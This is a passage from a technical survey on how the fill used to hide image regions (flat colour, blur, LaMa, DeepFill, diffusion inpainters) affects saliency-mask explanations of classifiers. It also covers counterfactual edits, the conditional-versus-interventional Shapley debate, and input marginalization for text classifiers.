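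LaMa made the images far more natural, but the explanations improved only a little. On 100 photographs, the average saliency metric went from −1.63 with flat colour to −1.82 with LaMa at its best setting, while scores for individual photographs varied much more than that. These scores use the best of 20 thresholds for each photograph, so they aren't comparable with FIDO's. LaMa also made the explanations slightly less repeatable. Lindl and colleagues think one reason is that the fill for a patch depends on which other patches are missing. Each explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, instead of 4.

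LaMa, too, returns only one fill per mask. Diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, are slower but can produce a different fill each time. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to test saliency maps. The paper's method removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the model fills scattered single pixels poorly. A search like FIDO's would probably need similarly coarse masks.

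Averaging over plausible values has become routine outside image classification. Shapley values divide a prediction among the input features by comparing the model's outputs when different sets of features are known. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the standard way to define the output for a partly known input is now the same conditional average that Zintgraf and colleagues used. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) compares such explanations for data that vary in space and time. It includes two learned models that sample the hidden values given the visible ones, and it describes their results as close to real data but still imperfect.

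Any error in the generative model carries over into the average, so it helps to repeat the analysis with a different model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this when it removed objects from scenes and measured how the descriptions changed. Its main findings held with a different type of inpainter. The same check on a saliency mask would show whether the region depends on the choice of inpainter.

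There is also evidence that generative models may not improve every kind of explanation. Integrated gradients, a popular method that doesn't use a mask, adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a reference image, usually black, to the photograph. Several recent versions use generative models to make the path pass through more natural images. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found that these versions also change the reference image. When they tested the two changes separately on three datasets and two classifiers, the natural paths brought no consistent benefit. Averaging over straight paths from random noise ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

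This result doesn't transfer directly to masks. Integrated gradients follows a path fixed in advance, while a mask search looks for images that change the classifier's output, so unnatural images distort its results more. In FIDO's ablation, random colours scored 0.784 and CA-GAN −0.092, but these fills differ both in how natural they look and in whether they vary between draws. Kavak and Wachinger recommend changing one factor at a time. For FIDO, that would mean running the search once with a single natural fill per mask and once with several fills from the same inpainter, then comparing the masks.

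## Choosing the inpainter and the question it can answer

The choice between a deletion and a preservation objective depends partly on which kinds of hole the inpainter can fill naturally. In a deletion search, the mask removes the object and the inpainter fills the hole using the surroundings. In a preservation search, the mask keeps part of the object and the inpainter has to supply everything else.

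### Deletion and preservation with the same inpainter

Chang and colleagues chose preservation for FIDO because a deletion search can succeed accidentally by raising the score of any of 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used the same inpainter, which they call DeepFill and Chang and colleagues call CA-GAN, and came to the opposite conclusion. The inpainter was trained to fill a hole with content that matches the background, not to build a background around an isolated object.

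Agarwal and Nguyen tried both tasks on 50 ImageNet photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to an object or to the background. When DeepFill filled the bird's outline, it produced a realistic scene without a bird. When it filled everything except the bird, feathers and beaks appeared in the background, because DeepFill copies partly from the rest of the photograph and only the bird was left.

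They judged these images by eye, but the problem matters for a preservation mask because if the inpainter adds a second beak, the class score no longer depends only on the pixels the mask kept.

Both arguments are sound, because one is about the classifier and the other is about the inpainter. A better inpainter could weaken either one. More natural fills give a deletion search fewer ways to succeed by accident, and an inpainter that can generate backgrounds makes preservation more practical.

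Newer inpainters alone have not solved the background problem. In *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024) had diffusion inpainters generate a scene around a single object. The inpainters often extended the object, for example by lengthening table legs, turning a bench into a bed, or merging a swan with a rock. They attribute this to the inpainters' training, which taught them to fill in missing parts. Adding a second network that takes the object's outline as an extra input reduced the expansion by a factor of 3.6 on average. Such a network could help a preservation search, but this one was trained on the outlines of whole objects, and a preservation mask may keep only a seal's whiskers.

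Deletion has a related weakness, because the inpainter may redraw what the mask removed. Lee, Benes and Yeh (2025), in *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models*, report that diffusion inpainters tend to draw complete, unobstructed objects. They use this tendency to work out the full shape of partly hidden objects, and this worked with all four inpainters they tried. If a deletion mask covers only the back half of a dog, the inpainter may therefore fill it with the back half of a dog. The class score would then hardly change, even if the classifier had relied on those pixels.

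### How much of the object each fill removes

Agarwal and Nguyen also measured how well different fills remove an object. They outlined the bird in 1,000 photographs, filled the outline in four ways, and ran the Inception v3 classifier on the results:

| Content inside the bird's outline | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
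| Noise | 4.4% |

The bird's silhouette remains visible with blur, grey or noise, and blur also leaves its colours roughly in place. Blurred objects are still three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, and greyed-out objects 1.5 times, though Agarwal and Nguyen write that the ratio is three for both.

Noise lowered accuracy the most, so this test alone does not favour inpainting. But noise also adds a strong texture, which may push the classifier towards another class however much of the bird is left. Inpainting reduced accuracy to a fairly similar level while producing a plausible photograph. The remaining 8.9% accuracy is hard to interpret, since a classifier might guess the species from the habitat.

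Greying out the background can change a classifier's output even when the object stays visible. In one photograph, the classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background but not the car lowered it to 0.003. Across 1,000 photographs, a 53 by 53 grey patch placed outside the object's labelled box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch.

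Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar problem in LIME, which greys out random combinations of patches. In 100,000 of these greyed-out images, made from 200 photographs, the classifier's top class was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) 20.5% of the time. When they inpainted the patches instead, the top classes were spread almost evenly. The exact percentage may not apply to ordinary photographs, because Agarwal and Nguyen had picked 100 photographs on which inpainting made LIME's explanations more repeatable and 100 on which it made them less repeatable.

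Blur, by contrast, removes too little. Across 2,000 photographs, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32 after the whole image was blurred. So for many photographs, a deletion search that uses blur as its fill can't make the score collapse, however much of the image it blurs.

### How much the inpainter improves the masks

Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill to three existing methods: LIME, a grey patch that slides across the image, and Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, which they call MP. They tested these on 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a scene dataset. They used a separate ResNet-50 classifier and a separately trained DeepFill for each dataset.

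Adding the inpainter to MP did not produce more accurate masks. Agarwal and Nguyen blame MP's unstable optimisation and its area and smoothness penalties, which left the fill little influence on the result. They therefore designed a simpler search, MP2:

1. Start with a mask of 28 by 28 cells that keeps the whole image.
2. Compute how strongly the class probability responds to each cell.
3. Set the two cells with the strongest response to 0, and fill the removed region with blur.
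4. Repeat until the class probability falls to chance level, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365.

MP2 has no area penalty, total variation penalty, jitter or fixed number of steps. Its only protection against intricate shapes is the coarse grid. MP2-G is the same search with DeepFill instead of blur. Each cell is either kept or removed, so the inpainter always has a clearly defined hole to fill.

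The results separate the effect of the new search from that of the inpainter. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP, blur | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 |
| MP2, blur | 24.40% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2-G, DeepFill | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| FIDO, DeepFill | 27.90% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |

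(A box around the whole image fails on only about 39% of these photographs, compared with 59.7% of ImageNet's full validation set, so the localisation errors are not comparable with those from earlier experiments.)

The localisation error fell by 5.32 points from MP to MP2-G, and 4.95 of those points came before the inpainter was involved. DeepFill contributed the other 0.37 points, or about seven photographs out of 2,000. It contributed more than the search to the deletion score, accounting for about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet and three quarters on Places365. The inpainter's apparent importance therefore depends on the metric. The deletion test fills pixels with a constant value, so it gives no special advantage to masks made with an inpainter.

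The inpainter affected localisation more in the methods that had filled removed regions with grey. The sliding patch's localisation error fell from 41.9% to 38.95%, and LIME's fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. LIME with DeepFill had the lowest (best) deletion score on both datasets, 0.1171 on ImageNet and 0.1582 on Places365, although Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G beat every other method on this test.

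They also take MP2-G's lead over FIDO as confirmation that deletion works better with an inpainter than preservation does. The table doesn't support this, because MP2 with plain blur also beats FIDO in all three columns. The two methods search for masks differently, use different grid sizes and stop at different points, and any of these could explain the gap. Localisation also favours deletion, because a deletion mask has to cover most of the object before the score collapses, while a preservation mask can succeed with a small part of it. A fair comparison would run the same search and inpainter with both objectives, and would score the results with a metric other than bounding-box localisation.

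### LaMa and larger holes

LILI is Lindl and colleagues' version of LIME that uses the LaMa inpainter. Its images were much closer to real photographs than those filled with flat colours or by DeepFill, as measured by the Fréchet distance between 10,000 photographs and five altered versions of each. An inpainter that perfectly restored every removed object would also have a distance close to zero, so a low distance is evidence that the images are realistic but not that the objects were removed.

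LaMa did restore some objects. In one photograph, a patch covered three rose hips but left thin slivers of their edges uncovered. LaMa redrew the rose hips from these slivers, and the altered image looked much like the original. LIME's usual way of dividing a photograph into patches often leaves such slivers along the borders of objects.

Lindl and colleagues solve this by making every hole slightly larger than its patch. They trace the patch's outline and add all pixels within a small square around each point on it. They enlarge each patch once, and when LIME removes several patches together, the hole is the union of the enlarged patches. In the rose hip photograph, the larger hole covered the remnants, and LaMa filled it with background.

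They measured only a modest benefit from this step. In the table, LIME with flat colours has an average saliency metric of −1.63 on 100 photographs (lower is better).

| Pixels added around each patch | LaMa | DeepFill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.77 | −1.64 |
| 3 | −1.82 | −1.70 |
| 5 | −1.73 | −1.65 |
| 8 | −1.69 | −1.74 |

Widening the hole by three pixels improved LaMa's score by 0.05, and widening it by eight made the score worse than not widening it at all. These differences are small, since scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than one unit at every setting. With eight extra pixels, DeepFill scored better than LaMa. A larger hole removes more of the object's edge but also some of what lies next to it, so the map becomes less precise. The best margin presumably depends on how closely the patches follow the objects.

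Filling patches with a flat colour can fail badly on individual photographs. Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing the replacement colour on a picture of a sticking plaster. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them, but LILI did. Flat fills can fail because the replacement colour is close to the colour of the patch it replaces, or because the patch's shape reveals what was there.

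The evidence on repeatability conflicts. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with five sets of random samples and found that DeepFill made the maps more alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average rose from 0.553 to 0.647 with 50 patches per image, and from 0.163 to 0.371 with 150. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times per photograph and measured how well the rankings of the top ten patches agreed. Flat colours scored 0.889, LaMa 0.852 and DeepFill 0.723, so DeepFill made LIME less repeatable in this test.

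The two comparisons used different baseline fills. Agarwal and Nguyen used uniform grey, which often drove the class probability close to zero whichever patches were missing and so left LIME little to learn from. Lindl and colleagues, who also used a different implementation of DeepFill, filled each patch with its own average colour, which alters the photograph much less. The earlier gain may therefore be due more to grey being a poor fill than to DeepFill being a good one. Even in the earlier experiment, plain LIME was more repeatable on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, while DeepFill did better on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. Agarwal and Nguyen think this reflects the kinds of image that DeepFill can complete well.

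DeepFill roughly doubled the time LIME needs for an explanation, to about 9 seconds, and LaMa was even slower. Lindl and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models produce better images, but they considered diffusion too slow because LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images per explanation.

### Fills from diffusion models

Diffusion is more practical when someone has already chosen the region and needs only a few fills. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector found at least one seal with a confidence of 0.40 or more in 44 test photographs. The researchers outlined these seals with a segmentation model and used Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The detector then found nothing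 in 36 of the 44 photographs.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seal's form rather than its surroundings. Their test shows that the detector usually needs something inside the seal's outline. But removing the whole seal removes its shape, colour and texture together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

Replacing the seals with boats was harder. Only 20 of the 44 edits contained a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those. The other 24 edits removed the seal without adding a boat. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suspect that the detector confuses boats with seals, but generated boats may not look like real ones seen from a drone. Real aerial photographs of boats would be a better test. In another example, two edits looked almost the same, but the detector found nothing in one and reported a seal with a confidence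 of 0.45 in the other. Generating several fills for each hole with the diffusion model would show how common such disagreements are, but the researchers fixed the random seed for all their experiments.

They also replaced everything around an object without producing the stray beaks and stretched table legs. They generated 15 kinds of background on blank canvases and pasted the original seals onto them, so the generator had no object to copy or extend. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 composites, although it missed 31.8% of those on beaches. Because the backgrounds were generated independently of the kept pixels, some composites put a seal in an office. These composites can be used to test whether the detector recognises a seal in strange places, but not what it would output given that seal's likely surroundings.

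Before these experiments, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainters by eye. LaMa and FLUX, a newer diffusion-type model, often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills. SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, was photorealistic but inconsistent, and the older Stable Diffusion was the most reliable. LaMa had given by far the most natural images on LIME's patches, so an inpainter that works well on one kind of photograph and hole may not work well on another. Anyone planning a mask search should first try the inpainter on a few dozen of their own images, with holes like those the search will make.

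Diffusion models are slow, which limits how widely people can use them. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one A100 GPU for 50,000 samples, or about 8.6 seconds per image. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 images would take 2.4 hours, and FIDO's 300 batches of four masks each would take almost three hours. Their own removals took 4.5 seconds per photograph, or 3.0 seconds with simple boxes in place of precise outlines. Even at 3.0 seconds, 1,000 fills would take 50 minutes. They recommend the method for investigating selected failures, not for routine use. It would take less computation to search with a fast inpainter, then use a diffusion model to refill the finished mask several times with different seeds.

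### Sampling a fill and optimising an edit

With all these inpainters, the classifier may influence where the hole is, but it does not directly influence what fills it. Other methods use the classifier to steer the fill towards a chosen class. The altered photograph then shows one change that would have led the classifier to a different answer.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) confines this change to a region fixed in advance. Earlier methods could alter the entire image. When one turned a jay into a bulbul, it changed the bird's head, its feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change caused the new label. If the method may change only the head, that change must have caused it.

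The difference from ordinary inpainting is easy to write down. Let $x_K$ be the kept pixels, $x_R$ the fill and $\hat c$ the class with the highest score. An inpainter samples from $p(x_R\mid x_K)$. Sobieski and colleagues sample only from the fills that give the target class $y$:

$$p(x_R\mid x_K,\,\hat c=y)=\frac{p(x_R\mid x_K)\;\mathbf{1}\{\hat c(x_K,x_R)=y\}}{\Pr(\hat c=y\mid x_K)}$$

In the earlier pond example, the hidden region contained open water, reeds or a duck, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the duck made "drake" the most likely class. An inpainter that samples correctly would draw a duck one time in five. An edit with "drake" as its target would show a duck every time, even if only one natural fill in a thousand contained one. The denominator, 0.2 here, is the chance that a natural fill gives the target class, and it can't be determined from the edited image.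 Sampled fills are therefore suited to measuring how much the classifier depends on a region, while an optimised edit can show what would have to appear there for the classifier to give a particular other answer.

In practice, Sobieski and colleagues use a model related to diffusion that starts from the masked photograph instead of pure noise and completes it in steps. At each step, the region moves in the direction

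$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log f_y\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the unfinished image, $\hat x_0(x_t)$ is the model's estimate of the finished one, and $s$ sets the strength of the classifier's influence. The first term makes the image more natural and the second makes the target class more likely. The classifier has never trained on noisy, unfinished images, so its gradient on them is unreliable, and evaluating it on the estimated finished image helps. Sobieski and colleagues also smooth and rescale this gradient, and they start from a partly noised version of the original content so that the edit preserves more of it.

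The method was tested on pairs of similar ImageNet classes: zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), cheetah and cougar, and two breeds of cat. With the settings that gave the most realistic images, the label changed in 94.7% to 100% of cases. For the zebra pair, the Fréchet distance was 8.0, compared with 33.1 for the best earlier method.

Sobieski and colleagues say that these edits support causal conclusions about the classifier. The edit did cause the new label, because nothing else changed, but this does not show that the region was important for the original label. When the researchers replaced the chosen regions with random shapes covering 10% to 20% of the image, the edits still changed the label in 87.6% to 96.9% of cases. If almost any region of that size will do, a successful edit is weak evidence that the classifier had relied on that region. In one photograph of a cat, changing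 either the paws or the snout was enough to get the label "tiger".

Steering by the classifier's gradient also brings back the risk of adversarial patterns. The natural-image term limits them, but a faint pattern inside a realistic tiger's paw could still cause part of the change in the classifier's output. Running the edited photograph through a second, independently trained classifier would be a useful check, though some adversarial patterns fool more than one network.

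The size of the hole also matters. The inpainting model was trained on holes of up to 30% of the image and began to have difficulty at around 40%, so when Sobieski and colleagues edited whole objects, they left out photographs whose object was larger than that. The method therefore can't be used on close-ups in which the object fills most of the frame.

Edits are most useful for telling similar classes apart. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Egyptian cat that could be mistaken for a Persian. Saliency maps for the two classes both highlight the face, so they don't show how the classes differ. The cat in the edited photograph has longer, fluffier fur. Someone with a finished saliency mask could then use such an edit to find out which property of the marked region distinguishes one class from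 another.

Newer methods also let the region change during the edit. At every step, *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) selects the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients and lets only them and their close neighbours change. It is more than 30 times as fast as DiME, the diffusion method it builds on, and changed the label in 99.4% to 100% of cases across datasets of faces, street scenes and ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, its images were less realistic than those of Sobieski and colleagues, with Fréchet distances of 32.5 to 37.4 compared with 8.0 to 23.0.

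Guo and colleagues select the pixels where a small change most affects the score of the new class, which may not be the pixels that supported the old label. They warn that the gradients used for this selection are noisy on ImageNet and can put the region in the wrong place. The Fréchet distance may not reveal a misplaced region, since they also note that it can be biased when most of the photograph stays unchanged. Edited images also have uses beyond explanation. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how classifiers process visual cues, runs the network on a photograph with one cue removed and uses that run as a matched reference for constructing interventions on the network's internal layers.

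## Checking whether a plausible fill puts the evidence back

A good inpainter fills a hole with whatever the rest of the photograph makes likely, which may be what the mask removed. The class score then stays high, and the removed region looks unimportant even if the classifier depends on it. This is the main objection to natural fills, and it is why Kolek and colleagues used noise in ShearletX. They were worried about preservation, where a mask can discard pixels the classifier needs as long as the inpainter restores them. The remaining pixels may then make little sense as an explanation.

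Sometimes the inpainter restores an object from parts of it left outside the hole, as when LaMa redrew the rose hips from slivers at their edges. A slightly larger hole fixes this, but it doesn't help when the clue is in another part of the photograph.

### A horse and its saddle

Suppose that in a collection of photographs, every horse wears a saddle and every saddle is on a horse. One photograph in ten contains a horse, and the scenery is unrelated to whether a horse is present. In one photograph, the horse (feature A) covers 20% of the image and the saddle (feature B) covers 5%. The classifier uses only A, giving "horse" a score of 0.9 when the horse is visible and 0.1 when it isn't.

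Let $r$ be the probability that a natural fill contains a horse, given the pixels that remain. After the mask removes the horse, the average score is

$$0.9\,r + 0.1\,(1-r) = 0.1 + 0.8\,r$$

If the saddle is still visible, $r = 1$ and the score stays at 0.9. If the saddle is gone too, $r = 0.1$ and the score falls to 0.18. A grey fill never contains a horse, so the score is 0.1 in both cases, assuming the grey itself doesn't affect the classifier.

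| Removed region | Share of the image | Score with natural fills | Score with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 20% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Saddle | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Horse and saddle | 25% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Everything except the horse | 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everything except the saddle | 95% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With natural fills, removing the horse alone changes nothing, so a deletion mask has to cover both the horse and the saddle. A preservation mask keeps only the saddle, because the inpainter draws a horse under it and the saddle covers a quarter as much area. This mask is small and neat, but it marks something the classifier never uses. With grey fills, the deletion and preservation searches both find the horse.

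The assumption about grey matters a lot, though. If a grey patch in place of the saddle happened to lower the score to 0.1, a deletion search would choose the saddle's 5% over the horse's 20%. Either fill can therefore lead the search to the saddle, the plausible fill by restoring the horse and the grey fill by introducing an artifact.

A fill can put evidence back even if the features don't always occur together. Removing the horse lowers the score by $0.8\,(1-r)$, so if three saddles in four were on horses and the rest on racks, the drop would be 0.2 instead of 0.8. Real inpainters are less capable than this ideal one, but Agarwal and Nguyen saw feathers and beaks appear around an isolated bird. Similarly, a goose still scored 0.999 after FIDO kept only a small region of it, but that score may partly reflect what CA-GAN drew around the kept pixels.

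### What the saddle mask gets right

Defenders of natural fills can reply that the saddle correctly shows which pixels carry the information that determines the output, whereas the grey mask shows which pixels the classifier uses. Anyone who sees a saddle in an image from this collection can predict that the classifier will answer "horse". Fong and Vedaldi judge an explanatory rule by how often it mispredicts the classifier's response on ordinary images, and the rule "the score is high when there is a saddle" is perfect by that measure.

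The rule would fail on a horse without a saddle. No natural perturbation could reveal this in advance, because no photograph in the collection shows one without the other. Finding out whether the classifier uses the horse or the saddle requires an image from outside the collection, which brings back the risk of artifacts. A better inpainter would not remove this conflict, because it would make $r$ more accurate, and the accurate value here is 1.

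### The same dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who work on Shapley values have had this argument since about 2019, mostly over tables of data. To compute a feature's share of the credit, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when the feature in question appears, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

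$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The dispute is about what $v$ should do with the unknown ones, $\bar S$:

$$v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big],\qquad v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional removal samples the unknown values from those that occur with the known ones, as an ideal inpainter does. Interventional removal ignores the known values, for example by filling the hole with the patch at the same position in a random photograph. A grey fill is a simple version of this that uses one fixed value.

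In the horse photograph, the credit to divide is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. Under conditional removal, whichever feature comes first gets all of it, so the horse and saddle average 0.36 each. Under interventional removal, the horse gets 0.72 and the saddle gets nothing. A preservation mask with natural fills gives everything to the saddle, because the saddle takes up less area.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional removal. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the inputs given to an algorithm. Horses and saddles may go together in the world, but only the inputs cause the algorithm's output, and a person can change one input without changing the others. An explanation of the algorithm should describe the effect of such changes. Their simplest example is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, with two binary features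 that always agree and are 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional removal attributes half of that difference to $x_2$, even though the function ignores $x_2$, while interventional removal attributes all of it to $x_1$.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional removal. They argue that two models with the same output on all realistic data should get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ. They trained a network on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it by penalizing any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the records. The credit that interventional Shapley values gave to sex fell to zero, while the credit from conditional values stayed close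 to that for the original network. An auditor using the interventional values would have missed that the network's decisions had hardly changed.

Their other main argument is that interventional removal feeds the model combinations of values it has never seen. They generated records with 20 features that were all noisy readings of one hidden value. The outliers were the 1% of records in which the first five features showed the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Mixing values from different records had created new outliers, which are the tabular equivalent of fill artifacts.

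Each side also offers a test that favours its own definition. Janzing and colleagues compared both kinds of value with the "true" credit in linear models, which they took to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. That product is exactly the interventional Shapley value for such models. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features and found that conditional values matched the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature. This confirms the undisputed point that conditional values measure the information in the data.

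Frye and colleagues also avoided fills by training a second network to predict the classifier's output directly from an incomplete input. On handwritten digits, the second network's mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for generated fills and 0.045 for mixed images. This doesn't avoid the saddle problem, because a network that has learned to predict the output from a saddle will predict 0.9.

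### What each choice implies

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, imagine the reverse of the census example, where a model obeys a fairness rule that forbids it to use some feature. Conditional values may still give that feature a lot of credit, making the model look as if it broke the rule. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but conditional removal still gave them credit. If the rule bans the feature only as an input, the interventional value of zero is the right answer, but if it also bans stand-ins for the feature, the conditional value is a useful warning.

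Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace each missing feature with a fixed baseline value, which gives features the model doesn't use exactly zero attribution. They acknowledge that on images this is likely to produce unrealistic mixtures of black pixels and pixels from the original photograph.

Conditional values depend heavily on how they are estimated. If no other record shares any value with the one under study, a single known feature identifies the record, and all the features get equal credit. Averaging over similar records avoids this, but the credit then depends on how similar the records have to be. Photographs almost never share an identical patch, so filling any hole also depends on which images count as similar, and this may differ between inpainters.

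Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between interventional and conditional removal a catch-22. Interventional removal can test a model on impossible inputs, such as when one feature is the product of two others and only the product changes. Conditional removal makes the credit depend on what counts as a feature. They show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the credit of all the others, even though the model behaves the same. In the horse photograph, dividing the saddle into four patches, each enough to infer the horse, would lower the horse's credit from 0.36 to 0.14.

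A user can settle some of this by declaring which features must come first. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) average only over orders that respect the declared precedence, and their method also accepts weights that make some features tend to come later. With conditional removal, whichever of the horse and saddle must come first gets all 0.72. The precedence comes from the user's knowledge and not from the classifier, so it can't reveal which of the two the classifier uses. Lee, Liu and colleagues suggest varying a feature's weight to see how much its credit changes, which would at least show that the split between horse and saddle is unstable.

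According to Sarpong and Commey, interventional removal suits debugging, while conditional removal suits measuring how well a feature predicts the output in the observed data. The two give the same answer only when the features are independent, and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent.

### "Double Trouble" with text classifiers

The most direct evidence that fills restore what they should remove comes from work on text. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested Input Marginalization (IM), which applies Zintgraf and colleagues' weight of evidence to words. IM hides one word and uses BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, to generate likely replacements. It then weights each replacement by the probability BERT gives it.

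In one of their examples, the classifier has to detect that "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and "A group of people prepare cars for racing" contradict each other. People mark "hot" and "air" among the important words. BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997 and "air" with 0.9877, so almost all the weight falls on the original sentence and both words get nearly zero credit. They still got nearly zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights. The credit for these words therefore came from BERT and gave no information about the classifier.

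BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs like the one about balloons and 65% in longer reading-comprehension texts. When the first guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that a word with a probability of 0.81 can get a credit of at most 0.19. That limit holds for differences in probability, but IM uses log-odds. Suppose the classifier's probability is 0.99 and would be zero with any other word in that position. A word that BERT predicts with probability 0.81 then gets a credit of 4.6, while one it predicts with probability 0.9997 gets 0.04. The problem is therefore severe only for words that are almost certain from their context.

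Pham and colleagues compared IM with simply deleting the word and closing the gap. Deletion agreed better with the words people had marked. In the reading-comprehension texts, it recovered 29% of them and IM recovered 6%. Agreement with people doesn't prove that the classifier used those words, so they also removed the words each method ranked highest from the film reviews and retrained the classifier. A better ranking should lower its accuracy more. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6% for deletion and 76.2% for IM. At 20% and 30%, and in all three tests that replaced the words instead of deleting them, the difference was not statistically significant.

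The team that introduced IM had reported that it worked better than simpler methods. Pham and colleagues traced this to the metric. The table gives deletion scores adapted to text, where lower is better:

| Texts and how the test removes words | IM | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |
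| Sentence pairs, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. The same bias can affect images, and Chang and colleagues acknowledged it when they used CA-GAN both to make their masks and to fill the holes when scoring them.

Natural fills did help when many words were missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so BERT had little unnaturalness to repair. LIME removes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT's top predictions improved LIME's rankings in all nine retraining comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 points, although the rankings agreed slightly less with people.

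This suggests that which problem is worse depends on the size of the hole. A small hole leaves plenty of context, so a natural fill is likely to restore the evidence, while a crude fill does little damage. As the hole grows, a crude fill looks more unnatural and the remaining context gives fewer clues for restoring the original. Most image masks remove large regions, which favours natural fills, but the inpainter can still redraw the object if a preservation mask keeps one distinctive detail.

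### Checks to run on a mask

A fill that looks natural may still leave the evidence in place, so it needs a separate check. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of editing a text to change a classifier's answer. The methods based on large language models produced the most natural edits but often failed to change the answer.

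The easiest check is to look at the filled images, which a mask search normally discards. If the fill contains a horse, the high score doesn't show whether the classifier needed the original one. If the inpainter can produce different fills, a handful is too few to check. Even if a quarter of all fills contained horses, ten draws would miss them about 6% of the time. Thirty fills without a horse make a share above 10% unlikely. For a preservation mask, classifying a crop of the preserved region avoids the inpainter. The saddle alone, enlarged to the classifier's input size, would score 0.1.

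The next step is to fill the same hole with an inpainter and with something that ignores the context, such as grey or a patch from another photograph:

| Score with the inpainter | Score with grey | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The classifier uses the region, and the context can't replace it |
| Stays high | Falls | The inpainter restored the evidence, or the grey caused the fall |
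| Falls | Stays high | The fill contains evidence for another class, or the grey left a recognisable outline |
| Stays high | Stays high | The classifier doesn't need this region while the rest is visible |

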